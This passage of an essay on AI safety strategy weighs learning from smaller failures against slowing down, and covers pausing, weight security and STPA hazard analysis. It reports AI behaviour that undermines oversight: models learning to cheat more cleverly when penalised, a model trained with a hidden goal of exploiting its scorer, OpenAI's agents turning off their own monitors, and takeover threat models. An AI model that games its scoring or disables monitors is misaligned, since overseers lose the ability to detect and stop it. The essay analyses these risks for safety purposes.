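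This is why the two sides often don't address each other's arguments. Yudkowsky's defenders say the question was always whether people can learn enough, so replying "but we can learn" doesn't answer it. One commenter compared that exchange to someone asking whether they will sell enough paintings to pay the rent and being told that selling paintings brings in money. Marks accepts that the disagreement is about degree, but complains that Yudkowsky doesn't engage with the best reasons for expecting work on weaker systems to help. Another commenter thought experience with forecasting counts against sudden, unpredictable jumps, so anyone who predicts one needs to argue for it.

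The disagreement is about how likely a dangerous AI is to differ, in some way that matters, from the weaker AIs used to test a safety method. Suppose a method passes 100 tests on weaker AIs without a failure. If the dangerous AI resembles them, the method's failure rate is probably below 3%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the dangerous AI differs in a way that matters, and that the method would then fail half the time. This adds 10 percentage points of risk. Another 10,000 successful tests would remove almost all of the 3% but none of the 10 points. Marks would presumably put the chance of such a difference well below 20%, and Yudkowsky close to 100%.

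Developers could gather some evidence on this by predicting in writing, before each new model is finished, how well the last model's safety methods will work on it, and then checking. The evidence so far is mixed. Broader training carried over better than narrow repairs in Anthropic's experiments, but Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Even a good record of such predictions would cover only steps between models whose failures were survivable.

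The record of zero catastrophes is less informative still. In the earlier calculation only a failure raises the estimated rate, so the estimate for an irretrievable failure would fall every year until the failure happened, when it would be too late to use a better estimate. People have to learn about such a hazard from its early stages instead. For example, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), an edition of three public lectures, describes the attack on Hugging Face as following almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim for full control.

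### Where to spend

If Christiano, Carlsmith and Marks are right that people can learn a lot from smaller failures, spending money on repairing them can make a product safer now and provide knowledge for later. Gaining that knowledge requires finding out why the failure happened and whether the repair works elsewhere, which a company in a hurry may skip. The repair can also conceal the problem. Christiano warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview, that Christiano expects better scoring of models' work to help for the next few model generations, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

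Researchers can also produce a failure on purpose and study it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. They asked four teams who didn't know the goal to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Studies like this test a detection method before anyone depends on it, and they avoid hindsight because the investigators don't know the answer. But the researchers planted the goal themselves, and an AI that had acquired a goal on its own and wanted to hide it might be much harder to catch. If Yudkowsky is right about how different superintelligence will be, such studies are still worth doing, but no number of them would justify building it.

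General defences such as the response team in the earlier budget example are no help once an irretrievable failure has happened. The only useful defences are ones that act before the failure becomes irretrievable, such as monitoring that detects an escape and a reliable way to stop the systems involved.

A company's ability to pause also depends on other measures, such as security. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Christiano's worry that a company might want to slow down during very rapid progress but be unable to, because its models or methods would leak or be stolen and someone else would carry on. Suppose a pause would prevent disaster 60% of the time if the weights were safe from theft, and never if they weren't. If there is a 20% chance that the weights are safe, a plan to pause has a 12% chance of working. If better security raises the 20%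 to 80%, the plan has a 48% chance. Unlike fixes that overlap, security and the ability to pause make each other more useful, so a company that scored each on its own would undervalue both.

This is the strongest argument for Anthropic's six weeks, which went largely to security. It is also why Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their secrets. He thinks that without a slowdown there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, and that building AI as fast as possible would lead to a takeover with roughly 50% probability. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. He is the best-known defender of learning from experiments, and he believes smaller failures teach a great deal, but he still thinks people need more time to learn from them.

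The time needed to make AI safe depends on how hard the problem is. Amodei writes, in an essay quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter. Yudkowsky compares trying to make superintelligence safe with present methods to asking aerospace engineers for a contagious virus that makes people immortal. Competent engineers would refuse because they would know they couldn't do it. On that view, almost no money should go to this work, and the money should go to preventing superintelligence from being built.

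Slowing down has drawbacks that are easy to leave out of a list of fixes. Patients wait longer for any cures that AI would have found, and competitors may catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. It concludes that restricting American companies' computing or their use of AI in research would use up a sizeable part of the lead, but probably not all of it. Holding back releases might even preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would have less to copy. That conclusion matters a great deal when weighing a pause, and it depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American work.

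Companies would also need a way to check that everyone had slowed down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain value until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be good but not as good as other methods. One problem is that a company could cheat by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. The measure also misses any progress made after pretraining.

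Given so much disagreement, some people look for measures that are worth having under most views. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, argue that the American government should take "low-regret" steps now. These would let it slow the automation of AI research later if the danger proved real, and little would be lost if it didn't. Building the means to slow down requires less sacrifice than slowing down. But the means are useful only if somebody decides to use them in time, and at OpenAI in June 2026 nobody stopped the test after an alert went off.

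### Checking the controls before they fail

Systems-safety engineers have a method for finding this kind of weakness in advance. Roel Dobbe argued in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that developers can't establish safety by examining an AI model alone, because harm also depends on the people, rules and equipment around it. Dobbe draws on Leveson, who wrote about the crash near Cali. In her method of hazard analysis, called STPA, analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, rather than with a list of broken parts. Then they draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and of the information each controller gets back. Finally they ask how each control action could lead to harm if nobody takes it, if someone takes it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long.

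OpenAI's order to halt a research job is an example of a control action. Nobody gave the order in June, and in July it would have come about a week late. Someone could also give it needlessly so often that staff began to ignore it, or let a job resume before anyone had understood the alert. Each of these failures would need a different fix. The analyst then examines the information behind the order, which comes from monitors that OpenAI's own agents have been able to turn off. An analyst who asked in advance whether the controlled system could interfere with its controls would have had a reason to look for this weakness.

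STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, so it produces another long, unranked list, but it does suggest which items to move up. Viking 1 survived many small faults while engineers could still send it corrections, and was lost when a fault affected the antenna they needed for sending them. People may be able to repair the damage from a flaw in an ordinary part of an AI company's systems, but a flaw in the monitoring, the halt system or the protection of the weights can make some other, ordinary failure irretrievable. These flaws may seem minor for years because nothing goes wrong until somebody needs the control, so ranking by past incidents would put them near the bottom.
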